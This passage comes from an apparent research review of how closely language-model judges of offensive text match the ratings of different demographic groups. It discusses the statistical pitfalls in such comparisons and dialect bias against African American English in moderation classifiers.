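A regression using only the dataset and the raters' gender and ethnicity had a pseudo-R² of 0.015, so it barely predicted which ratings the judge would match. Adding the other factors raised this to 0.213. Matches were less common on difficult texts and more common for sensitive raters and for those who agreed with their group.

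The increase is partly expected, because all four extra factors come from the same human ratings that the judge is supposed to match. When people disagree about a text, no single verdict can match them all, so difficulty will predict mismatches for any judge.

Controlling for sensitivity can also remove part of what a researcher wants to measure. Suppose Black raters give some posts higher scores because they recognise a harm that others miss. Holding sensitivity fixed compares them only with White raters who also gave high scores, which hides the difference. Seeing results both with and without this control is therefore useful. In Alipour and colleagues' data, adding all the controls slightly widened the gap between Black and White raters, so the controls didn't account for it.

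The judge's overall strictness causes a similar problem for exact agreement and *s*. If two groups rank every text in the same order but their ratings average 2.4 and 2.6, a judge that averages 3.5 will usually look closer to the second group, though it may simply be too strict for everyone. One check is to shift the judge's scores until their average matches that of all the raters combined, then recalculate the gap between its agreement with each group. If the gap disappears, the judge looked closer to the second group more because of its strictness than because it agreed with that group about particular texts.

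### Testing the difference between groups

A significant correlation with a group usually means only that the correlation isn't zero. If a model's judgments correlate significantly with those of White raters but not with those of Native American raters, the difference between the two correlations may be due to chance, so researchers have to test that difference directly.

Ordinary tests for comparing two correlations assume the two come from separate data. Here, both involve the same judge and the same texts, so Alipour and colleagues used Steiger's Z test, which accounts for the overlap. Suppose a judge's ratings of 300 texts correlate at 0.60 with one group's and 0.50 with another's. Treating these correlations as independent gives a p-value of about 0.08. If the two groups' average ratings correlate at 0.8 with each other, Steiger's test gives about 0.001. The overlap makes the test more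 sensitive because an unusual selection of texts tends to move both correlations in the same direction.

However, Steiger's test doesn't account for how many raters are behind each average. The gap between 0.69 and 0.44 in the earlier illustration would come out as highly significant, since the observed correlations do differ. Researchers have to deal with unequal numbers of raters before they run the test.

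Alipour and colleagues also used bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies. They resampled individual ratings 1,000 times, which can make results look more certain than they are when a few people supplied many of the ratings. In one of their datasets, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, 280 people gave an average of about 390 ratings each. Black raters supplied about 4% of the ratings, which at that average would come from about 11 people. Resampling raters instead of individual ratings would show how much the result depends on those 11.

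Movva and colleagues accounted for unequal group sizes with a permutation test. They shuffled the raters' demographic labels 5,000 times and recalculated GPT-4's correlation with each group, which showed the range of correlations to expect from random sets of raters of the same size. GPT-4's actual correlations with all ten groups, defined by race and gender together, fell within these ranges. But the ranges were wide, and Movva and colleagues concluded that the dataset was too small to show whether GPT-4 matched some groups better than others. The lack of a significant difference therefore isn't evidence that GPT-4 matches all groups equally well.

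Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Alipour and colleagues' main comparison covered 27 pairs of groups for each of two models, or 54 tests. If no real differences existed, a 5% threshold would still produce nearly three significant results on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here would require a p-value below about 0.0009. Alipour and colleagues used Holm's method, which applies this threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it slightly for each larger one.

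### How well people match each other

Few individual raters would have a correlation above 0.6 with the average rating. In Movva and colleagues' data, GPT-4's verdicts, reduced to safe or unsafe, had a correlation of 0.59 with that average, higher than 81% of the individual human raters had.

This comparison can favour the model. Alipour and colleagues compared each person with the average of the other raters, but compared the model with the average of all raters. When a text has only two ratings, the model is compared with the average of two people, and each person with only one other. If q is 0.3, this alone would lower the person's correlation by about 19%. Two of their datasets had fewer than three ratings per text on average.

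Even when a model does better than most people, its remaining disagreements may follow a pattern. Movva and colleagues found 27 conversations that GPT-4 rated safe and most people rated unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot had given apparently harmless advice on a sensitive subject such as health or law. In another 21 conversations, GPT-4 was stricter than most people, mostly because the chatbot had made a biased statement or hadn't objected to one from the user. A filter based on GPT-4's verdicts would repeat these disagreements.

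Newer tests measure whether a model could replace one of the human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person did. This requires the same people to rate every text, which rules out most crowdsourced datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. For each text, it draws a panel of, say, three human ratings, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement within panels changes.

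The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than a set margin, which is 10% by default. If human agreement is 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.70 and may rise to 0.77, so agreement may fall to 0.23. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets covering many kinds of tasks, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. Choosing the best prompt for each model raised the number of passes to 95.

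A model can pass this test and still consistently disagree with a minority. In the earlier example of nine raters, seven from group A and two from group B, a judge that always agrees with group A would make the panels agree more, because it would sometimes replace a dissenter. Omar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest running the test separately within each group. That requires at least three raters from the group for every text, but POPQUORN has about one Black rater per text.

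### What Rasch measurement adds

The measures described so far combine the judge's strictness with its view of particular texts. Rasch measurement, which Kennedy and colleagues used to build the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, estimates the two separately. *Rating the Raters* (August 2026) extends the method to language models.

The researchers had nine models answer the dataset's ten questions about its comments. They kept the comment and question values from the human ratings and estimated each model's severity and use of the answer scale. All nine models had lower severity than the median human rater, so they flagged comments more readily. GPT-5.4 was closest to the median, at −0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest, at −1.27. The difference of 1.09 means that Llama had about three times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring labels.

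One severity value per model still hides a lot, so the researchers added a term for each combination of model and question:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ − μ

The first four terms, for the comment, question, rater and label, come from Kennedy and colleagues' equation, and μ is a particular model's extra severity on a particular question. Of the 90 values of μ, 30 were significantly different from zero. Every model was more likely to apply the overall label "hate speech" than its general severity predicted. The models were mostly less likely than predicted to label a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide.

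Individual comments help explain the pattern. One swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people rated it as dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models. Another described violence against disabled people. People and models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people also rated it as genocidal, compared with 11% of the models. The models seem to have interpreted the severe questions more literally than people did.

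This would barely have shown up in a correlation. The researchers built a separate scale from the models' answers alone, and it ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (rank correlation 0.92). A developer who looked only at that number could reasonably conclude that the models and people shared a definition of hate speech.

The same approach can show whether a judge's severity depends on things that shouldn't matter. Asking the ten questions in reverse order made four of the nine models significantly more reluctant to choose hateful labels. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up a label fell by almost half. The researchers also added a term for the group a comment was about, and found that all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, while most were more reluctant to flag comments about gay people.

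These results compare models with a scale based on all the human raters together, so they don't show which raters the models resemble. A researcher could find out by estimating each human group's severity on each question and comparing it with the model's. The results also don't show how models judge their own text, because people wrote all of the comments. With human ratings of a model's own output, a researcher could use a similar method to estimate whether the model is more lenient when it judges text it wrote.

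### Checking a claim that a model resembles a group

- How many people from each group rated each text, and does the gap survive when the numbers are equal?
- Did the groups rate the same texts, and did the judge answer the same question?
- Would the gap remain if the judge were stricter or more lenient overall?
- Did the researchers test the difference between the groups, and allow for the number of comparisons they made?
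- How often would a random set of raters of the same size produce a gap this large?
- Does the gap appear in other datasets, including ones with text that the model wrote itself?

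## Which groups of raters models resemble by default

Four research teams made the first comparisons between default judges and groups of raters. Each used one dataset of offensive or unsafe language, and each reached a different conclusion about race.

Santy and colleagues recruited 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries through LabintheWild, a website for online experiments. Of these, 484 rated whether texts were hate speech, and GPT-4 judged the same 300 texts. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.39 with Asian Americans' average ratings, 0.38 with White raters' and 0.37 with Black raters'. A difference of 0.01 is too small to show that models match Asian Americans best, though a review by Alipour and colleagues lists the study as evidence for that claim.

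In Santy and colleagues' test, the first two correlations were significant and the one for Black raters narrowly missed significance. This is weak evidence about race, because they tested only whether each correlation differed from zero. They also seem to have corrected for the number of tests twice, once in the p-values and again in the threshold. With a single correction, the result for Black raters would be significant too. GPT-4's highest correlation with any group was 0.85, for people in their seventies, who supplied only 24 ratings.

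*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on POPQUORN, a dataset of Reddit comments rated by a representative US sample. The models' offensiveness scores were closer to White raters' averages than to those of Black or Asian raters. But POPQUORN has only about one Black rater per comment, so noise alone could explain some of the models' distance from Black raters.

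Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, avoided this problem on the same dataset by comparing the ratings of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with those of individual raters. They also accounted for each rater's habits. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o's ratings were 0.22 points further from Black raters' ratings than from White raters', and Claude's were 0.19 points further. The researchers found no significant difference for Asian raters.

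Movva and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings of 350 chatbot conversations with those of human raters. They found no significant difference in agreement for any group, but had too little data to rule one out. Raters of the same race and gender varied a lot in how closely they agreed with GPT-4. The standard deviation of individuals' correlations with GPT-4 was 0.107 across all raters and ranged from 0.075 for Latina women to 0.132 for Asian men within groups, so knowing a person's group usually did little to narrow down how well GPT-4 would match them.

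### Three larger studies

Later studies covered more datasets, more models or both. Alipour and colleagues had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash judge texts from five datasets of offensive language and hate speech, asking the models the question that the human raters had answered. The table shows GPT-4o mini's correlation with each group's average ratings. A dash means they didn't analyse the group in that dataset.

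| Dataset | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White | Black raters' share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | – | 0.72 | – | 0.80 | 34% |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 9% |
| NLPositionality | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 7% |
| POPQUORN | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.67 | 13% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 4% |

The correlation was higher for White raters than for Black raters in all five datasets, and Gemini showed the same pattern. No other difference between groups was consistent. The correlation for Hispanic raters was slightly higher than for White raters in the Social Bias Inference Corpus and lower elsewhere. For Asian raters, it was almost the same as for White raters in NLPositionality and much lower in POPQUORN.

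In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B label texts for four tasks: toxicity in NLPositionality, offensiveness and politeness in POPQUORN, and toxicity in comments by Wikipedia editors. Each model labelled every text under three versions of the prompt, which gave 75,223 labels in total. The researchers then estimated how a rater's gender, race and education changed the chance that a model's label would match the rater's.

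The models agreed more with White raters on POPQUORN and more with non-White raters on NLPositionality. Within each dataset, the three models mostly favoured the same groups, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign that the cause lay in the data or the raters, not in the models. But models that learned from similar text and feedback could also share a bias.

The estimated probabilities of agreement with any group ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.5 appears to mean no difference. At 0.55, a model that matched 60% of one group's ratings would match about 65% of the other's. How much raters disagreed about a text predicted whether a model would match one of them far better than the rater's group did. Brown and colleagues concluded that the under-representation of particular groups "is not a substantial concern", although they acknowledged that their mixed results can't provide clear evidence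 about bias.

Occhipinti and colleagues tested the most models, 23 from five families with downloadable weights (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3). The models had between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, each paired with its instruction-tuned version. The models judged the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails, both from POPQUORN, and the intimacy of tweets. The three tasks had 7,210 texts and 43,402 human ratings in total.

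With the tasks combined, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. On the similarity score *s*, where 1 is a perfect match between the model's probabilities and the group's ratings, the average gap between the models' scores for White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. These gaps are equivalent to moving about 36% and 19% of the model's probability, respectively, by one point on the five-point scale. The models matched men and women about equally well.

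These combined figures overstate the gap for offensiveness. On that task alone, 9 of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closer to White raters than to Black raters, and the average gap was only 0.023.

### Why the conclusions differ

Three studies used the NLPositionality ratings of hate speech and got different results by race. Santy and colleagues found that their judge matched Asian, White and Black raters about equally well. Alipour and colleagues found that theirs matched Black raters much less well than the others, and Brown and colleagues found that theirs agreed more with non-White raters than with White ones.

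The studies differ partly in what they asked the models. The human raters had read a definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at a social group, with examples explaining that swearing at a camera doesn't count. Alipour and colleagues asked the models about hate speech too. According to Brown and colleagues, Santy and colleagues had asked GPT-4 about a broader category that included rude and unreasonable language. Brown and colleagues also used a broader question, asking whether each text was toxic. A model that counts rudeness will match raters who understand "hate speech" loosely, whatever group they belong to, so these results partly reflect how each group understood the question.

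The results also depend on how raters are grouped. Brown and colleagues combined everyone who wasn't White, which would hide a problem that affects mainly Black raters. In Alipour and colleagues' version of NLPositionality, Black raters supplied only about a fifth of the non-White ratings, and the judge matched the much larger group of Asian raters almost as well as it matched White raters. Black raters supplied about half of the non-White ratings in Schäfer and colleagues' sample of POPQUORN, the dataset in which Brown and colleagues found that models favoured White raters.

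The non-White group in NLPositionality may be mislabeled. Santy and colleagues asked only people in the United States about their ethnicity, and answering was optional. Yet Brown and colleagues count 766 non-White raters, 296 White raters and just 19 whose race is missing. The 766 probably include many people in other countries who were never asked. If so, the comparison is partly between White Americans and people outside the United States.

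Much of the remaining conflict comes from the choice of measure. Alipour and colleagues found only a small race gap when they analysed exact matches, although their gap of 0.25 between two correlations sounds far more serious than a probability of 0.55. Holding other factors fixed, the odds that a model matched a rater were 11% lower for Black raters than for White raters. If the model matched 60% of White raters' answers, it would match about 57% of Black raters'. This would be about 0.53 on Brown and colleagues' scale, well within the range they consider unimportant.

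The two teams therefore found race effects of similar size on a similar measure and disagreed mainly about how to describe them. Alipour and colleagues emphasised that the gap between White and Black raters recurs, while Brown and colleagues emphasised that the effects are small and that other patterns don't recur. Alipour and colleagues' own regression also supports the view that the race effect is small. Making a text more difficult by two standard deviations reduced the odds of a match by about 83%, compared with 11% for race.

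### How much of the White–Black gap remains

The correlations in the table exaggerate the gap between White and Black raters, because most datasets have many more ratings of each text from White raters. In Annotators with Attitudes, which has four White ratings and two Black ratings per post, GPT-4o mini's gap was 0.08. The gap was 0.25 in both POPQUORN, which has about six White ratings for every Black one, and NLPositionality, which has more than eight. The unequal numbers of ratings alone could produce gaps of roughly these sizes in all three datasets.

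The better evidence comes from analyses that don't compare a large group's average with a small group's. There are three:

- Alipour and colleagues' regression used individual ratings and found the three-point difference in exact matches.
- Schäfer and colleagues also used individual ratings and found that models were about 0.2 points further from Black raters.
- Occhipinti and colleagues' check with one rating per group left every instruction-tuned model closer to White raters.

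All three find a gap in the same direction, so it is probably real, but each has a weakness. In Alipour and colleagues' regression, models matched Asian raters no better than Black raters, even though the correlations showed a closer match with Asian raters in most datasets. Their finding that only the White–Black gap recurs therefore depends on using correlations. Occhipinti and colleagues' check with equal numbers combined all three tasks, so it doesn't establish that the gap for offensiveness alone would remain.

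Schäfer and colleagues gave the models a different answer scale from the one people used. The human scale ended at "very offensive", but the models could also choose "extremely offensive", which made "very offensive" the fourth of five points. A model that agreed with a person that a comment was very offensive would therefore score it one point lower. This makes models look less similar to people who give high ratings, and Pei and Jurgens found that Black raters gave higher ratings than White raters in this dataset. Some of the 0.2 points may come from the difference in scales.

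The open models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested don't have this problem, because they used the same five answers as the human raters. On average, the base models rated comments as more offensive than people did. Black raters gave higher ratings than White raters, so overly strict models should be closer to Black raters. Yet every base model was closer to White raters on this task, so strictness can't explain those gaps, although unequal numbers of raters still might.

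Four of the studies, by Sun, Schäfer, Brown and Occhipinti and their respective colleagues, also relied on the same dataset, POPQUORN. If its few dozen Black raters happened to be unusual, all four studies would share the resulting error. The other four datasets used by Alipour and colleagues therefore provide better confirmation than testing more models on POPQUORN would.

A three-point difference is also small compared with how often these judges disagree with raters from any group. In the example above, the model gives a different answer from White raters 40 times in 100 and from Black raters 43 times. The extra three disagreements affect one person's experience of a filter less than the first 40 do, but they matter more if they are concentrated in a particular kind of text, which an average across a whole dataset can't show.

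These figures also don't show the direction of the disagreement. A judge could match Black raters less well because it keeps comments they find offensive, which would leave people exposed to abuse, or because it flags comments they consider harmless, which would remove their ordinary speech. A developer would need to fix these errors in opposite ways.

### Education, age and gender

Occhipinti and colleagues' combined result, that models resemble college-educated raters, comes largely from politeness, where all 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to people with a college degree. On offensiveness, 9 of the 12 were closest to people with a high-school education or less. On intimacy, the models split evenly.

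Brown and colleagues found the same reversal with different models, which agreed more with college-educated raters about politeness and less with them about offensiveness. Schäfer and colleagues' results only partly match this pattern. GPT-4o's and Claude's politeness ratings were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from those of people who hadn't finished high school than from those of people with more education, though not every comparison was significant. Education made no significant difference for offensiveness.

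One possible explanation is that politeness in a work email follows conventions people learn in offices and universities, and instruction-tuned models have had a lot of practice writing in that style. Whether a Reddit comment is offensive depends less on such conventions. Nobody has tested this explanation, and all three studies used ratings from the same few hundred people, so their agreement covers only one dataset. It isn't safe to assume that a model used to filter harmful text will favor the judgments of educated raters.

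Some evidence suggests that instruction-tuned models are closer to younger people. Schäfer and colleagues found that the gap between raters' offensiveness scores and those of GPT-4o and Claude grew by about 0.01 points for each additional year of the rater's age. Over 40 years, that adds up to about 0.4 points, twice the difference between Black and White raters. Older raters in POPQUORN also gave higher offensiveness scores, so the mismatch between the two scales may have inflated this result as well. Most of the instruction-tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested were closest to the youngest group when the tasks were combined, but the closest group varied by task.

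Models don't consistently resemble one gender more than the other. Occhipinti and colleagues found average gender gaps below 0.01 on *s*. In Alipour and colleagues' data, correlations were higher for women in four datasets and for men in the fifth, while the regression on exact matches showed slightly closer agreement with men overall. Sun and colleagues found that most of their models were closer to women on politeness, but only one of the nine differed significantly by gender on offensiveness.

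These results cover only men and women, because the datasets contain too few ratings from anyone else. Santy and colleagues included non-binary people and found that GPT-4's ratings matched theirs less closely than those of men or women. Non-binary people supplied 329 hate speech ratings, compared with 2,357 from women, so their average ratings were much noisier.

### Political views

Raters' political beliefs may well affect their ratings more than their race or education does, but beliefs are harder to record. In Annotators with Attitudes, raters' racist beliefs and politics predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts better than their race did. Most of the datasets used to test models' default judgments don't record political views, so there is much less evidence about which political groups the models resemble.

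Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) built the dataset in *Hope vs. Hate* from comments on Fox News, CNN and MSNBC YouTube videos about LGBTQ+ issues. They had a Republican, a Democrat and an Independent label each of 3,750 comments as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. Several language models that had not been trained on these labels agreed more with the liberal raters.

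The design has a clear advantage over the studies of race because exactly one rater from each political group labelled each comment. A larger group therefore can't look closer to the model merely because its average is more reliable. Agreement among the three raters was moderate (Fleiss' κ = 0.43), so a model's labels could still match one group's more closely than the others'.

However, the question was about a comment's attitude, not its offensiveness. Two people can agree that a comment is hostile to gay people but disagree about whether it is offensive, or the reverse. If some conservative raters labelled hostile comments as neutral because they agreed with them, a model that only recognised the hostility would look liberal. To find out whether a model shares liberals' values or only recognises hostility as they do, researchers would have to ask about attitude and offensiveness separately.

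The models were also not very accurate. Before any training on the dataset, a small Llama 3 model matched the majority label for 55% of the test comments, and a small Mistral model for 66%. Training on the labels raised the Llama model's accuracy to about 84%. The political lean of a model that often mislabels comments may not predict the lean of a more accurate one.

A result about LGBTQ+ comments can't establish a model's general political default, since conservatives in *Annotators with Attitudes* were more lenient than liberals about anti-Black posts but stricter about swearing. Researchers would need a dataset that contains both kinds of text, rated by equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that telling a model to adopt a left-wing or right-wing persona changes what it flags as hate speech, but that doesn't show which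 group's judgments the model resembles without the instruction.

### Country and native language

Santy and colleagues concluded that datasets and models mostly match the judgments of people from Western, English-speaking countries. GPT-4's judgments of hate speech had a correlation of 0.42 with those of people living in English-speaking countries and 0.17 with those of people in Latin America.

The regional groups differ in size even more than the racial groups do. People in English-speaking countries supplied 3,819 ratings of the 300 texts, or nearly 13 for each, while people in Latin America supplied 53 in total. Latin American raters also agreed with one another less. The table roughly estimates the correlation to expect if GPT-4 matched every region's underlying views as well as it matched those of English-speaking countries. The estimate applies the formula for the reliability of an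 average to Santy and colleagues' figures for agreement within each region.

| Where raters live | Ratings | Observed correlation | Expected if GPT-4 matched all regions equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 3,819 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Protestant Europe | 387 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Catholic Europe | 172 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| African and Islamic countries | 116 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Orthodox Europe | 90 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
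| East Asia | 83 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Latin America | 53 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The observed and expected figures are close for every region except East Asia. With 90 ratings, a correlation could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction, so the shortfall for Orthodox Europe means little. Sparse data is enough to explain why GPT-4 seemed to match most regions so poorly. GPT-4 may have matched East Asian raters unusually well, but 83 ratings are weak evidence for this, and the estimate of agreement within such a small group is also unreliable.

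GPT-4's correlation was 0.42 with native English speakers and 0.36 with other speakers, but this difference also disappears after correction. Native speakers supplied about 12 ratings per text and other speakers about three. Correcting for this and for agreement within each group changes the correlations to roughly 0.45 and 0.48, which gives no sign that GPT-4 favoured native speakers.

This doesn't show that models treat all countries alike, because the texts were all in English and the volunteers were people who had found an English-language website. People who have little in common with English-speaking internet users are the least likely to appear in such a sample and the most likely to disagree with a model. For example, Santy and colleagues note that a system built around American English could miss "presstitute", a term of abuse for journalists in India. A dataset can reveal this problem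 only if it includes such words.

D3CODE would allow a fairer test because people from all eight of its regions rated every comment, though the comments are also all in English.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version might show whether a default comes from web text or from later training. Occhipinti and colleagues studied 11 such pairs, plus one instruction-tuned model without a base version. The table shows their main results for both types.

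| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| White–Black gap in *s*, all tasks | 0.089 | 0.047 |
| The gap with one rating per group | Much smaller, and reversed in a few models | Smaller, but still favours White raters in every model |
| The gap based on each model's most likely answer | Largely closes | Remains in every model, and is mostly larger than on *s* |
| Closest education group on offensiveness | College degree in every model | High school or below in 9 of 12 |
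| Closest age group, all tasks | Usually the oldest | Usually the youngest |

Most of the base models' apparent default is probably a result of group size. Base models spread probability evenly across the possible ratings, which fits a large group's varied ratings better than one person's rating. In the POPQUORN sample that Schäfer and colleagues used, White raters supplied 75% of the offensiveness ratings, and people with a college degree supplied more than any other education group. Every base model appeared to match these two groups best. The next two rows show why the first row is not evidence that instruction tuning cuts the racial gap in half.

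For instruction-tuned models, the racial gap remains after both checks, which suggests that it comes from later training. This is plausible because developers collect preferences from a fairly small number of paid people, and if few of them are Black, the model has less opportunity to learn where Black raters' judgments differ. But developers rarely publish who these people are, so outsiders can't check whether models trained on more varied feedback have a smaller gap.

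Another possible explanation is that pre-training gives models a slight preference for White raters' standards, but base models answer too erratically for it to show. Instruction tuning would then reveal this existing preference by making the answers more consistent. Instruction-tuned models were better judges overall, scoring 0.077 higher than base models on *s*, and a model that hardly responds to the text can't closely match any group's view of it.

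The results for age and education are harder to explain as instruction tuning making an existing resemblance clearer, because the closest group changed. It moved from the oldest raters to the youngest and, on offensiveness, from college graduates to people with less education. Tuning therefore seems to change whom a model resembles, at least on these characteristics. This conclusion is tentative because the base models' starting points were partly a product of group size.

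A more convincing test would follow one model through the stages of its later training and compare each version with equal numbers of raters from each group. If a gap between the model's agreement with Black raters and with White raters appeared at the stage that uses human preferences, and grew while overall accuracy stayed the same, those preferences would be the likely cause. Testing only the first and last versions can't separate the effect of the preferences from that of the written examples developers also use.

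### The models and texts behind these results

The commercial models in these studies are GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released by the end of 2024. The newest open models, from Occhipinti and colleagues' study, have at most 70 billion parameters. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

Better models won't necessarily lose these defaults. Among the instruction-tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested, larger ones matched human ratings more closely overall, with a correlation of 0.85 between *s* and the logarithm of the number of parameters. But a model can become more accurate for everyone while the difference between groups stays the same. Sun and colleagues found that the larger GPT and Tulu 2 models favoured women's ratings of politeness more strongly than the smaller versions, though two pairs of models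 are too few to establish a trend.

The NLPositionality ratings suggest that models' agreement with human raters may have improved unevenly across groups. In Santy and colleagues' study, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with those of White raters and 0.37 with those of Black raters. In Alipour and colleagues' later study, the correlations for GPT-4o mini were 0.66 and 0.41. The two teams used different questions as well as different models, and the small number of Black raters limits how high their correlation can go. Even so, a developer who saw only the improvement in the overall score would have little reason to notice that the correlation had risen much less for Black raters.

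People wrote almost all the texts in these studies: Reddit and YouTube comments, tweets, emails and discussions among Wikipedia editors. The exception is the study by Movva and colleagues, in which GPT-4 judged replies from LaMDA, an older Google chatbot, in conversations with users. None of these studies compared a model's ratings of its own output with the ratings of different groups.

The defaults could well be different for a model's own text. A recent chatbot rarely produces the insults and slurs that fill these datasets, so most disagreements about its replies would concern things like a stereotype in a story, a joke in dialect or advice that some readers consider dangerous. A model might match White raters slightly better than other raters on Reddit insults, but show no difference, or a larger one, on its own stories.

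## Testing whether the model penalises a dialect

A judge can match Black and White raters equally well and still mark down African American English (AAE). Black and White raters in *Annotators with Attitudes* didn't differ significantly in how they rated AAE posts, so if both groups marked the dialect down, a judge that did the same would match both. Comparing a judge's verdicts with each group's shows whose ratings it matches, but a dialect test is needed to show whose way of speaking it treats as harmful.

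An average over mixed texts can also hide the problem. Suppose a judge flags 6% of harmless texts in Standard American English and 15% of harmless texts in AAE. If one harmless text in 20 is in AAE, the judge flags 6.45% of harmless texts overall, a figure that doesn't reveal the higher rate for AAE.

### The paired test

The cleanest test holds the meaning of a text fixed and changes only the dialect:

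1. Collect texts in AAE and write a standard English version of each.
2. Have speakers of AAE check that the two versions mean the same, that both sound natural and that neither is harmful.
3. Give every text to the same judge, with the same prompt.
4. Compare the two scores within each pair.
5. Pick one cut-off and compare the share of harmless texts that the judge flags in each dialect.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) includes a good pair of texts, which start "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in AAE and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in standard English. A less clean pair is "I saw his ass yesterday" and "I saw him yesterday", which Perspective API scored at 95% and 6% for toxicity, according to Sap and colleagues. The first sentence also contains a swear word, so we can't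 tell how much of the gap is due to dialect.

Suppose a developer has 200 harmless pairs and a cut-off of 0.5, and the judge's verdicts come out like this:

| | Standard version flagged | Standard version kept |
|---|---|---|
| AAE version flagged | 8 | 22 |
| AAE version kept | 4 | 166 |

The judge flags 30 of the 200 AAE versions (15%) and 12 of the standard ones (6%). McNemar's test leaves out the 174 pairs with matching verdicts, which give no evidence about the effect of dialect. In the other 26, the judge flags only the AAE version 22 times and only the standard version four times. If dialect made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the one flagged, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,900 tries.

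The result depends on the cut-off as much as on the judge. With the same scores and a cut-off of 0.8, the filter might flag six AAE versions and four standard ones, which would not show that the judge penalises the dialect. A developer should therefore test at the cut-off the filter will use.

The test should also include harmful pairs. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) say in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that moderation systems both silence people and leave them unprotected. Fixing one failure can worsen the other. Raising the cut-off for AAE would spare more harmless posts but also let through more abuse written in AAE, some of it aimed at other speakers of the dialect.

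### How the penalty got into the labels

Researchers first documented this problem in tweet datasets. In 2019, Sap and colleagues used a program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English (AAE). They compared its estimates with the labels in two widely used datasets. The likelihood of AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in one dataset and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the other.

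They then trained a classifier on each dataset. The first wrongly called 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The second wrongly called 26.0% of the non-abusive AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of the White-aligned ones. Raters had labelled these tweets non-offensive or non-abusive, so the classifiers were harsher on AAE than the raters whose labels they were trained on.

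The first classifier's accuracy did not reveal its high rate of false flags on AAE tweets. It was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of White-aligned ones. Given so few errors on AAE and so high a rate of false flags, at most about one AAE tweet in eight can have had a label other than "offensive". A classifier that had learned to call nearly all AAE offensive would therefore have high accuracy on these tweets.

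In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five datasets and ran them on tweets by people who mostly used Black-aligned or White-aligned language. One classifier classified 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the White-aligned ones. All five flagged Black-aligned tweets more often than White-aligned tweets in at least one category.

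These tweets weren't paired, so part of the gap could reflect what people wrote about or how much they swore. Davidson and colleagues checked this by comparing only tweets that shared a word, either "bitch" or a reclaimed form of the n-word. The gap usually shrank but didn't disappear. The two words appeared in at most 4% of Black-aligned tweets and at least 0.5% of White-aligned ones, so even if a classifier flagged every tweet containing them, they would explain only about a third of the 11-point gap. Other swear words may account for more of it.

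Sap and colleagues also tested whether the labels depend on what raters know. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat this as a clue to the author's race. A third was encouraged to consider the author's likely racial background. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

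| What raters were told | Could offend anyone | Offensive to me |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly lowered ratings of whether it offended the rater. About three quarters of the workers were White, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Whether or not they did, the ratings changed while the wording of the tweets stayed the same. Many datasets record how people react to a text without such information, and a judge trained on them learns that reaction. Ratings also depend on raters' beliefs, since people with stronger racist beliefs rated AAE posts as more racist.

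### Newer classifiers and judges

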